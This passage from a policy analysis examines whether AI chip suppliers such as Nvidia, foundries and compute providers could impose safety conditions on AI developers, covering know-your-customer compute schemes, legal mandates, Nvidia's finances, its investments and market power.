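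Thompson testified that every customer ordering from Texas Instruments must state the intended use of the chips and answer questions about military purposes. In some cases, according to The Insider's summary of the Senate report, the buyer ticked a box on an online form to confirm that neither the user nor the use was military. A chip designer could set a safety condition just as easily by asking every large buyer to tick a box confirming that it tests its models, but the answer would provide very little assurance unless someone checked it.

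Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons and their parts, told the subcommittee that manufacturers could trace chips much more easily if they required sales records from their distributors (Spleeters (2024)). AMD and Intel both said they already collected such records. So how much a supplier knows about where its chips go depends partly on what it chooses to ask its distributors.

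American chips were still reaching Russian weapons two years later. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reported in November that a Geran-4 drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026, too recent to be stock from before the invasion. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department had fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia. That sum is trivial next to a large chipmaker's revenue, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had already concluded in a separate report that the department's fines were too small to compel better compliance.

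In December 2025 Ukrainian civilian victims of Russian attacks brought five suits in Dallas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics, accusing them of negligence and "deliberate ignorance" (Kohanets (2025), in *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks*). At a hearing on 19 May 2026, the companies asked federal judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the case.

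Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, reports both sides' arguments. A lawyer for Texas Instruments argued that the plaintiffs had not linked the companies' chips to the attacks in question or shown that misconduct led to the chips' use in them. "Our clients are selling lawful products," he said. Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law leaves no room for a claim under state law. The plaintiffs answered that the same federal law requires companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When Judge Fitzwater asked how a court would know what ordinary care means for a chip seller, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied, "Expert testimony and common sense." Fitzwater said he would rule in the coming weeks.

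Fitzwater's question would be even harder to answer for AI safety. Export law forbids chip sellers from supplying Russia's army, but no comparable rule defines which AI developers are too careless to supply. If the Ukrainian plaintiffs won, chip companies would have a reason to investigate buyers more closely, but they might also avoid learning things that could later be used against them. Ukrainian civilians are already applying the theory to other products in *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, a suit filed in New York against a networking company whose equipment allegedly supported Russian battlefield communications (Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*).

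The case for neutrality is weaker for AI chips in one respect, because large buyers are easier to notice. Texas Instruments has more than 100,000 customers, and its chips are small enough to hide in a pocket. Buyers of 10,000 AI chips are few, and Nvidia can hardly claim that it would not notice them. The case is stronger in another respect, because a safety condition requires the supplier to find out more. In the Russian case, the supplier only has to find out where the chip went. A safety condition also requires it to find out how the buyer works, which shipping records cannot show.

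### Who gave the supplier a mandate?

Even a supplier with complete information might not be entitled to decide who may build AI. The public does not elect Nvidia's board, and a developer that a supplier turns away has only whatever rights its contract gives it, whereas one that loses a government licence can usually appeal. Chip companies also have their own commercial interests. Nvidia owns shares in some AI developers, and it could cite safety concerns about a competitor to justify a decision made to benefit one of them.

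Huang's complaint about Amodei also applies to suppliers: if it is wrong for one laboratory to decide that only a few should build AI, it is no better for the laboratory's supplier to decide it. Market concentration makes chips an attractive place to enforce safety, but it also makes private enforcement harder to justify as a supplier's share grows. One of ten suppliers makes an ordinary business choice when it refuses a customer, whereas a refusal by the only supplier is close in effect to a public authority's licensing decision, without a statute behind it.

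The US government used a version of this argument against Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for decisions about firing lethal weapons. The Pentagon objected that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces use technology, according to *Федеральний суд* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government is expected to fight the ruling.

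Lin's decision protects a supplier from retaliation for what it says, but it does not establish that suppliers should be the ones to set limits on use. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, which shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. A chip designer that attached safety terms to government purchases could expect a similar fight.

Those who favour conditions reply that selling to everyone is also a choice with foreseeable results. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the inquiry into Russian weapons, made this point about chipmakers that looked the other way (Blumenthal (2024), in *Chair Blumenthal Opening Statement*). Nvidia is not neutral now, either. While chips are scarce, it has to decide whose orders to fill first, and it has invested in some developers and not others. A supplier that already chooses among customers for commercial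 reasons cannot easily claim that it has no authority to choose for safety reasons.

A better defence of neutrality would admit that it is a choice and argue that the alternative is worse. A chip company that judged its customers one by one would make mistakes, favour its friends and answer to nobody, so a fixed rule of selling to all lawful buyers might do less harm. This argument works well against a supplier that refuses whomever it distrusts, but it is less persuasive against a published condition that applies to every large buyer and leaves the testing to an outside evaluator. Huang wants developers to work in the open, and a duty to publish a safety framework and admit an evaluator would make them do so. Such a condition would leave the supplier far less room for favouritism, but the supplier would still be choosing the threshold and the penalty on the public's behalf without a public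 mandate.

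## The case for the state setting conditions and suppliers checking them

A law could give chip suppliers the public mandate they lack. On this view, a legislature or agency writes the safety condition, and suppliers collect information about their customers, check it, and cut off those who don't meet the condition. Companies in other industries already do this kind of work. Banks report suspicious payments to the government. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in the cases that regulations specify, so they do not have to decide for themselves who is too dangerous to fly.

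Two papers from 2023 and 2024 developed the idea for AI. Both give the checking mainly to compute providers and not to chipmakers.

### A know-your-customer scheme for computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to identify their largest AI customers, much as banks have to identify their customers. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

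The scheme starts with a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations a customer runs. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total from their invoices. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days, or 7 million chip-hours, to reach 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold the EU later wrote into its AI Act. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that cost an estimated $50 million to train. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models at the time. Where a customer's needs were uncertain, the provider would set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier developer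 or far more than the threshold.

A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity. The provider would collect its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would then check these against government registries. The provider would also ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer plans to rent any of it to others. A customer that reached the threshold without completing these checks would lose access.

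Next, the provider would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Most of the suggested warning signs come from trade security and banking, such as being on the Entity List (the US trade blacklist), strong ties to a country of concern, or unexplained funding. But one is a request for much more computing power than today's leading models need. That could flag an American company whose paperwork was in order, because it was about to train an unusually powerful model.

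Finally, the government could order the provider to pause or end service. Egan and Heim added that if the government made the White House's voluntary commitments compulsory, providers could ask developers to confirm that they follow safe-development practices before letting them exceed the threshold. The scheme would then enforce a safety condition as well as trade rules.

Banking also shows how this arrangement can fail. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Bank customers also learned to split large transactions to stay under the $10,000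 reporting limit, and a developer could similarly split its training among several providers. Providers could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

### What a compute provider can check

The following year, Heim, Egan and their colleagues asked how well a provider could perform the four tasks they assign to it.

Record keeping is the easiest, because providers already collect usage data for billing. They would keep most of this data private and give it to the government only when the law required. Security is harder. Many providers can keep out opportunistic thieves if their customers also take care, but they can't keep out well-funded expert attackers.

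Providers can verify some of what their customers declare. Without looking at a customer's code or data, a provider can probably confirm its identity, estimate how much computing power it has used, and tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model). If a developer tried to avoid a reporting rule by declaring one large model as several small ones, the provider could compare the declaration with the pattern of use and refer a mismatch to the regulator. But it could not see what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a particular safety evaluation. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data while chips process it, will one day let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets.

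This is a serious limitation for safety conditions, which are largely about testing. A provider would have to rely on a certificate from a regulator or outside evaluator, and withhold computing power until the developer produced one.

A provider can easily cut off a customer's account, and it could also slow the service or stop one job while it investigates. It cannot yet stop one particular model wherever it runs without access to the customer's code. Heim and colleagues point out that providers could also write safety requirements into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. The supplier would then be setting the conditions again, which raises questions about its mandate.

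### Why these authors chose the compute provider

Egan and Heim call export controls on chips "blunt by necessity", because nobody can recall a chip after export or control what its owner does with it. A few chips may be harmless alone, but the owner can add them to others until the cluster is large enough to pose a risk. A provider that rents out computing power has a continuing relationship with the customer, knows how much the customer has used, and can cut off access at any point.

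A provider can also single out one customer. If Nvidia wanted to punish a careless developer that rents from CoreWeave, it could delay CoreWeave's next delivery, but that would hurt CoreWeave's other customers too. CoreWeave could close the developer's account without affecting the others.

The chipmaker would still have a job, but a smaller one. Heim and colleagues mention that governments could enforce security duties on compute providers by making those duties a condition of a licence to acquire AI chips. A chip seller would then only have to check that the buyer held a valid licence, which is much easier than judging how a developer trains its models. Egan and Heim note that the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries and companies that refused to take part, though they would have it try diplomacy first.

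Much of the advantage disappears when a developer owns its data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do, because the provider and the customer are then the same company. Heim and colleagues say a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor themselves and keep the same records, though they think the government would probably need extra legal authority to require this.

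Self-monitoring is a poor substitute for an outside check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that developers' reports do not remove the need for external oversight. A company is also unlikely to cut off its own computing power over a violation that only it knows about. When a developer buys chips for its own data centre, the chip designer may be the closest outside supplier left, and it can usually do no more than withhold the next delivery. Google designs its own chips, so that check would fall to the firms that help make them.

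### What became of the proposals

For a while, American policy moved toward having suppliers check conditions set by the state. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not made it final when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Trump's own 2021 order, which called for identity checks on cloud accounts to combat hacking, remained in effect.

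California came closer to a real safety check in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about their purpose, and be able to shut down their computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require the companies that rent them chips to check on them. Egan and Heim had also counted on a new federal rule to expose the owners of shell companies, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

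So legislators have kept the compute threshold but mostly dropped requirements on compute providers. Chip sellers do have to check their customers, including under a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, but those checks serve trade security.

### Regulating developers directly

A state that writes safety rules can also apply them directly to developers, without going through a supplier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, takes this approach. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and maintain strong security, and the government could block or deter dangerous releases. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.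 Computing power helps determine who is covered, but the summary of the framework gives chipmakers and cloud companies no role in checking compliance.

In November Anthropic's chief executive went further, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him saying that the government should be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases, under a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Parekh (2026),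 in *AI*, an investor newsletter article, compares the result to a licence to train.

The embedded evaluators would do much of what a supplier cannot. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already proposed in September that outsiders get roughly the same access as employees, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Evaluators with that access could see whether a developer had run its safety tests and what it did about the results. They could also do this at companies that own their data centres, where a scheme based on compute providers is weakest. Amodei has an interest in the rules his company, Anthropic, would face, but his proposal would bind it too.

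The measures Amodei wants from chip suppliers concern China. According to Stanton, he wants to combine domestic regulation with strong controls on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop China from using data centres remotely. Egan and Heim identified the remote-access gap in 2023. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the three export bills Amodei supports: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

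Amodei has also moved away from the rules suppliers could most easily check. In September he suggested limiting the computing power used for research into new capabilities. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds for what models can do, with a qualified agency blocking any model whose abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. Parekh notes that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while a capability threshold would not. Suppliers would also have less to check under a capability threshold, because a chip company can count chips but cannot measure a model's abilities.

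Suppliers could still help an agency find developers it did not know about. An agency can only place evaluators in companies it has identified, and a compute provider would notice a new customer renting 20,000 chips. Providers could also stop service to a developer that ignored an order to halt training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on inference. Compute providers could help check this, but it would be difficult because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, which can look like ordinary inference.

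Direct regulation, however, depends on Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passed. Stanton reports that Amodei still rejects self-regulation as a complete solution because one company that did not restrain itself could endanger everyone. Self-regulation by chip suppliers has the same weakness if a developer can buy from whichever supplier checks the least.

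### Where the three positions disagree

Part of the disagreement is over how much a supplier would lose by imposing conditions alone. The less it would lose, the less reason there is to wait for a law that also binds its competitors. A supplier's market dominance supports both sides, because it would make the supplier's refusal effective but also strengthens the argument for leaving the decision to a government.

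Willingness is a separate matter, since companies sometimes act against their short-term interests and sometimes resist rules that would cost them little. Conditions set by the state still depend on suppliers to carry them out properly, and a company that lobbied against a rule may do no more than the law demands. The best available evidence on this is how chipmakers have behaved under export restrictions.

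*Visibility* is a problem whenever suppliers have to check safety practices, whoever wrote the rule. A neutral supplier needs to know only whether a sale is lawful. On *legality*, a statute could require common terms that competition law might forbid suppliers to agree on among themselves.

Gun makers and drug suppliers have also faced demands to police their customers, sometimes under a legal duty and sometimes without one. The case for a state rule would be stronger if they acted only after lawsuits or penalties, while evidence that they did it well voluntarily would support asking chip companies to do the same.

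## What chip suppliers stand to gain or lose by imposing safety conditions

A chip company that asks a developer to publish a safety framework and admit an outside evaluator risks losing the order. The damage would depend on the order's size and profit, how likely the developer is to walk away, and whether anyone else wants the chips. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate. The expected loss is small if a condition applies to a single buyer, but it grows quickly if the condition covers every large buyer. Nvidia has also invested heavily in the customers it would have to discipline.

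### Nvidia's profits and its largest customers

Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sells, was 71.1 percent (Nvidia, 2026). The margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026. The company expects 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of its filing.

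When Nvidia loses a sale, it loses profit equal to almost three-quarters of the price, because its spending on research and administration stays much the same. A server maker earning a 10 percent margin would lose far less profit on an order of the same size. But high margins also make Nvidia rich enough to turn business away. Its operating income, which is what remains of revenue after production, research and administration costs, was $77.5 billion in the October quarter.

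Nvidia's sales depend heavily on a few companies. One direct customer accounted for 22 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $47 billion, according to Nvidia's segment note. In the six months to July 2026, the three largest direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent, together about $78 billion. Nvidia does not name them, and some may be server makers buying for many data-centre owners. Nvidia also estimates that some indirect customers each account for 10 percent or more of its revenue.

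Customers also owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July 2026, and five direct customers owed 70 percent of that. The largest debtor owed nearly $14 billion. Nvidia gives some financially strong customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data-centre projects, so a dispute over a safety condition could begin while the customer still owed Nvidia for the last delivery.

The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Some of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, which gives them an alternative to Nvidia's. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that Huang has very good reason to develop new customers by investing in neoclouds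 and AI firms, since some of the biggest buyers may cut back over time. A supplier trying to widen its customer base is unlikely to want safety conditions that give it more reasons to turn customers away.

### The expected cost of the sales clause

A simple formula gives the supplier's expected loss from asking one buyer to sign the illustrative clause:

*expected yearly loss = yearly sales to the buyer × gross margin × chance of losing the buyer*

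Suppose the buyer spends $20 billion a year, the supplier's gross margin is 70 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance that the buyer will leave rather than sign. The supplier then risks $14 billion in yearly gross profit, and its expected loss is $2.8 billion a year. Nvidia's operating income in the October quarter was about $850 million a day, so the expected loss equals a little over three days of operating income.

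The margin in this example is close to Nvidia's real one, but the 20 percent chance is only a guess. It would depend on what the condition demanded and how easily the buyer could switch to rival chips. If the supplier asked only for a published framework, the chance might be 2 percent and the expected loss $280 million. A strict limit on the size of the developer's next model might raise the chance to 60 percent and the expected loss to $8.4 billion. A supplier trying to limit its losses would therefore tend to choose conditions that developers hardly notice.

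Applying the clause to every customer multiplies the risk. With the same margin and the same 20 percent chance, Nvidia's expected loss on its three largest direct customers would have been about $11 billion in the six months to July, or 9 percent of its operating income. All three might also refuse together, and losing them would have cost Nvidia about $55 billion in gross profit over those six months, nearly half of its operating income. A supplier could reduce this risk by exempting its biggest customers, but they are the most likely to supply or run the clusters that train frontier models.

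### How a queue of buyers changes the result

The formula assumes that the chips go unsold if the buyer leaves. During a shortage, the supplier can sell them to the next company in the queue, and it loses only the difference in profit between the two sales:

*expected yearly loss = chance of losing the buyer × (gross profit from that buyer − gross profit from its replacement)*

The table applies this to the same $20 billion buyer.

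| What happens to the chips | Gross profit lost if the buyer leaves | Expected yearly loss at a 20 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else buys them | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Another buyer takes half at the same price | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Another buyer takes all of them at 5 percent less | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Another buyer takes all of them at the same price | None | None |

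Nvidia has been near the bottom of this table for some time. Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (StorageNewsletter, *Nvidia*, 2025), and the company still reported supply constraints the following summer. In these conditions, moving a careless developer to the back of the queue might cost Nvidia almost nothing, since the next buyer would take the chips.

The shortage could end, however, and Nvidia is spending heavily to increase supply. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion in July. It can cancel or adjust some of these agreements before placing firm orders, but if demand weakened, it would have to find buyers for many chips or pay for capacity it did not need. Refusing a customer would then cost Nvidia much more than it does today.

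After the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 in China, Nvidia had no other buyer for the chips and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations. A Rubin system built for a developer in Texas should be easier to resell, at least while other developers are waiting for chips.

If a developer leaves over a safety clause during a chip shortage, selling the chips to another buyer replaces only that year's profit. The developer may rewrite its software for another company's chips and stay away after the shortage ends, so the supplier could lose years of future orders. Still, a shortage is the best time for a supplier to introduce a safety clause, because terms that buyers accept then can stay in long contracts after it ends.

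### What the supplier might gain

Imposing safety conditions might protect a supplier against lawsuits like the Texas case over chips in Russian weapons. If a customer caused a disaster with an untested model, the supplier could defend itself better by showing that it had required outside testing. But if a supplier promised to check its customers, victims could sue it for checking badly, so a cautious lawyer might well advise Nvidia to promise nothing.

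Nvidia takes the threat of regulation more seriously, judging by the risks it lists for investors. It warned in August 2026 that restrictions on the hardware and software used to develop frontier models could raise costs, delay or halt new systems that use its products, and reduce the number of new customers. It also warned that the US government might require chip tracking and "throttling mechanisms" that could disable chips. If legislators decided such rules were unnecessary because Nvidia had voluntarily imposed a safety condition, the company could save far more than $2.8 billion.

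A working condition could also lead legislators to make it compulsory and stricter, because it would show that chip suppliers can check their customers' safety practices. Proposals have already hurt Nvidia's sales without becoming law. The company told investors that China's public questions about the H20, which followed American proposals for mandatory chip features, had discouraged customers from buying it. Foreign buyers might be similarly wary of an American company that asked to send evaluators into their laboratories.

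Nvidia also has an interest in openly published models, because it believes that demand for them promotes the use of its products worldwide. It warns that restrictions on supporting them could damage its business. In November it announced an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, which hosts many such models. A safety condition that discouraged developers from publishing powerful models could reduce demand that Nvidia is trying to build.

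The largest potential gain is avoiding an AI disaster that destroys demand for chips. Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on 18 November, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If a disaster halved that value because governments shut down data centres or customers abandoned AI, shareholders would lose $1.85 trillion. A safety condition that cost $2.8 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by about 0.15 percentage points, or one in 660.

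That threshold is easy to meet if the risk is substantial and the condition reduces it. But nobody can measure the risk or the reduction that precisely, and Huang, who dismisses talk of catastrophe, would presumably expect little benefit. Incentives inside a company also favour inaction, because a lost order shows up in the next quarter's results while an averted disaster never appears in the accounts. And the calculation includes only shareholders' losses. People who would be killed or injured in a disaster have far more at stake, but their losses affect Nvidia's profits only through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

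### Why one supplier pays for a benefit that others share

If Nvidia's safety condition prevented a disaster, AMD, Google, TSMC and every other chip company would benefit without having risked losing any orders. Economists call this a *free-rider problem*. Each company would like someone else to bear the cost, so the industry may never adopt conditions that would be worthwhile for it as a whole.

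Suppose a safety condition were worth $10 billion a year to all chip designers together. A designer that received 5 percent of the benefit would gain $500 million, too little to justify an expected loss of $2.8 billion. A designer that received 70 percent would gain $7 billion and should be willing to act alone. The free-rider problem is therefore least severe for a dominant supplier such as Nvidia, which has the most to lose if demand for AI chips collapses. As its rivals grow, its share of the benefit will shrink, and it will have less reason to impose the condition.

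Rivals have another reason not to join, because they can take the customers Nvidia drives away. At a 70 percent margin, a rival that imposed no safety condition and won the buyer spending $20 billion a year would gain $14 billion in yearly gross profit. An agreement among suppliers would remove that incentive, if competition law allowed it.

Whether the rival's sale also cancels the safety benefit depends on what the developer does:

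- It may accept the condition. Nvidia then keeps the sale, and the developer does the testing.
- It may buy enough comparable chips from a rival that asks no questions. Nvidia loses the profit, and the developer carries on as before.
- It may leave and fail to find enough chips elsewhere. Nvidia loses the sale, but the refusal slows the developer down.

If a developer can't buy chips elsewhere, the supplier gets the safety benefit without losing any sales. The supplier should therefore care less about the average chance of losing a buyer than about whether the buyer has another source. A condition that a developer can easily escape is the worst option, since it costs the supplier money and makes nobody safer.

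A chip shortage makes it harder, but not impossible, for a developer to escape one supplier's safety conditions by buying from a rival, because the rival has few spare chips. If Nvidia refused to supply a careless developer, AMD could sell that developer chips it would otherwise have sold to a careful one, and the careful one could buy the chips Nvidia had withheld. Both suppliers would still sell everything they made, and the careless developer would have all the computing power it wanted. It would lose time negotiating, waiting for delivery and adapting its software. That delay may be a useful penalty, but it would not by itself make the developer test its models.

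### Nvidia's investments in AI developers and neoclouds

Nvidia also finances many of the companies on which it might impose safety conditions. Osmonbekov reports that it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of its other support consists of commitments it may never have to pay, which should be counted separately from the money it has spent.

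| Form of support | Agreed | Paid or due |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI developers, financiers and other companies | $25 billion in further purchases, as of July | $58.1 billion paid in the nine months to October |
| Promises to rent neoclouds' unused capacity | $32 billion, as of October | Little or nothing due before fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027 |
| Guarantees for data-centre projects | Up to $118 billion, as of October | Due only if the tenant or partner defaults |
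| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass to other companies | $20 billion, as of July | Leases expected to start in fiscal 2028 and 2029 |

The $99 billion of equity investments that Nvidia held in July differs from the earlier figures because it includes changes in the value of the shares. In the six months to July, Nvidia's net gains on shares were $23.7 billion, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Gains fell to $1.8 billion in the October quarter.

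Nvidia's promises to neoclouds work like insurance. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment to rent to developers and other customers, and Nvidia agrees to rent any capacity the neocloud cannot fill. The agreements typically last six years. Nvidia's obligation falls as other customers rent the capacity, and if certain criteria are met, Nvidia also receives a share of what they pay.

Most of the guarantees concern the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to be finished in fiscal 2029, and each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease begins. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia might have to make payments, take over a lease or help find another tenant. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but might not be able to after a default.

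### Does a stake make Nvidia stricter or more lenient?

These investments arguably give Nvidia another way to impose safety conditions. It could require a safety framework before its next investment, just as it could before its next delivery of chips. The $25 billion in promised share purchases already depended on contingencies, and Nvidia can decide alone whether to support a further 3.8 gigawatts of capacity at the Ohio site. It also reviews companies before it helps to finance their data centres. Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive in November, told analysts that Nvidia looks deeply at a company's strength and plans. Its staff could ask about safety testing during the same review.

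The Ohio deal shows that Nvidia can obtain demanding terms in return for its support, but the main term, near-exclusive use of Nvidia equipment, was commercial. In its description of the deal, Nvidia does not mention any requirement for OpenAI to test its models or admit evaluators. Nvidia might have been able to obtain such a requirement, but the terms it described suggest that its priority was getting its equipment used.

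On the other reading, the investments tie Nvidia to its customers' growth. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes. A safety condition that slowed a developer could also reduce both, on a smaller scale. Kisner also said that a cynic might accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand, since the companies it funds can spend the money on its chips.

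The guarantees and neocloud agreements further increase what Nvidia could lose by penalizing its customers. If Nvidia withheld chips from OpenAI and OpenAI's revenue suffered, a default on the Ohio leases would become more likely, and Nvidia would have to cover some of the payments. If Nvidia pressed a neocloud to evict a careless tenant and the neocloud found no replacement, Nvidia might have to rent the empty capacity itself.

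The second reading is more convincing for companies that Nvidia has already financed. Nvidia's influence is greatest before it signs, when it can still refuse to invest, and weakens once its money depends on the customer's success. But a long commitment also gives Nvidia a reason to worry about serious accidents, because a 20-year lease is worth little if the tenant collapses after one. Nvidia might therefore ask developers to secure their models against theft or report incidents, which would protect its investment without slowing growth much. It has much less reason to ask them to delay a release or train a smaller model.

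### Foundries and cloud companies with their own chips

A foundry such as TSMC receives only part of what a developer spends on chips. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's cost of revenue was 25 percent of its sales, so Nvidia would spend about $5 billion to fill a $20 billion order, split among the foundry, memory makers, packaging firms and others. If the foundry received half of that and earned a 60 percent gross margin, its gross profit on the order would be $1.5 billion. With a 20 percent chance of losing the order, its expected loss would be only $300 million.

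A foundry normally cannot refuse only the chips intended for one developer, because Nvidia decides where they go. To make Nvidia comply, TSMC would have to threaten to stop or delay much more production, putting at risk its share of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Nvidia has committed to suppliers. Nvidia says it is continuing to expand its supplier base, and such a threat would give it a strong reason to do so faster.

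Developers would find it harder to escape a foundry's refusal, however. TSMC also makes chips for AMD and Google, so a developer could not avoid its condition by changing designers. But TSMC would be risking its relationship with its customers over the conduct of companies with which it has no contract, and designers would probably resist a manufacturer's interference in their sales.

A large cloud company that designs its own chips, such as Google or Amazon, loses less money by refusing a developer than a chip seller or a foundry does. When it closes a developer's account, it still owns the chips and can rent them to someone else or use them for its own work. During a shortage, it may lose only a few days of rent.

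Google's motives are more mixed than a foundry's because it rents computing power to developers whose models compete with its own. It could benefit from refusing one of them even if the safety concern were genuine. It could also benefit by renting its chips to a developer that Nvidia had refused on safety grounds. A developer that lost its Google account would have good reason to ask whether safety was a pretext, and Google would have trouble proving it wasn't without an outside evaluator.

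## How much market power chip suppliers have over AI developers

A developer that dislikes a supplier's safety condition can accept it, buy chips elsewhere, or keep using the chips it already has. The more the last two options would set the developer back, the more market power the supplier has. Nvidia still has a lot of this power over most of its customers, but noticeably less over the few companies that train frontier models. TSMC has more than Nvidia, but would find it hard to use against any one developer.

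### Nvidia's share of the market

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about two-thirds to nine-tenths, partly because they count different things. A developer cut off by a supplier has to replace that supplier's computing power, so computing power is the relevant measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is the number of 8-bit calculations it can perform per second divided by the number an Nvidia H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure is based on specifications, and real performance can differ.

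Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same measure for the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total for the five designers it covers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

Nvidia's share looks larger when measured by revenue than by computing power. The research firm IDC estimates it at about 81 percent of the AI data-centre chip market for 2026. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, which reports that figure, gives a range of 70 to 86 percent across different estimates. Broadcom, which builds Google's TPUs and several other custom chips, had $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its quarter to early August 2026 (Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*). That is less than a sixth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the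 quarter to October. But Google does much of the TPU's design itself and pays Broadcom for the rest, so a dollar of Broadcom's revenue probably represents more computing power than a dollar of Nvidia's.

Some industry researchers expect Nvidia's share of AI accelerators to fall from roughly 90 percent to around 70 percent by the end of 2026, mainly because the big cloud companies are installing their own chips (Kindig (2026), in *Nvidia Fiscal Q2*). Epoch's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

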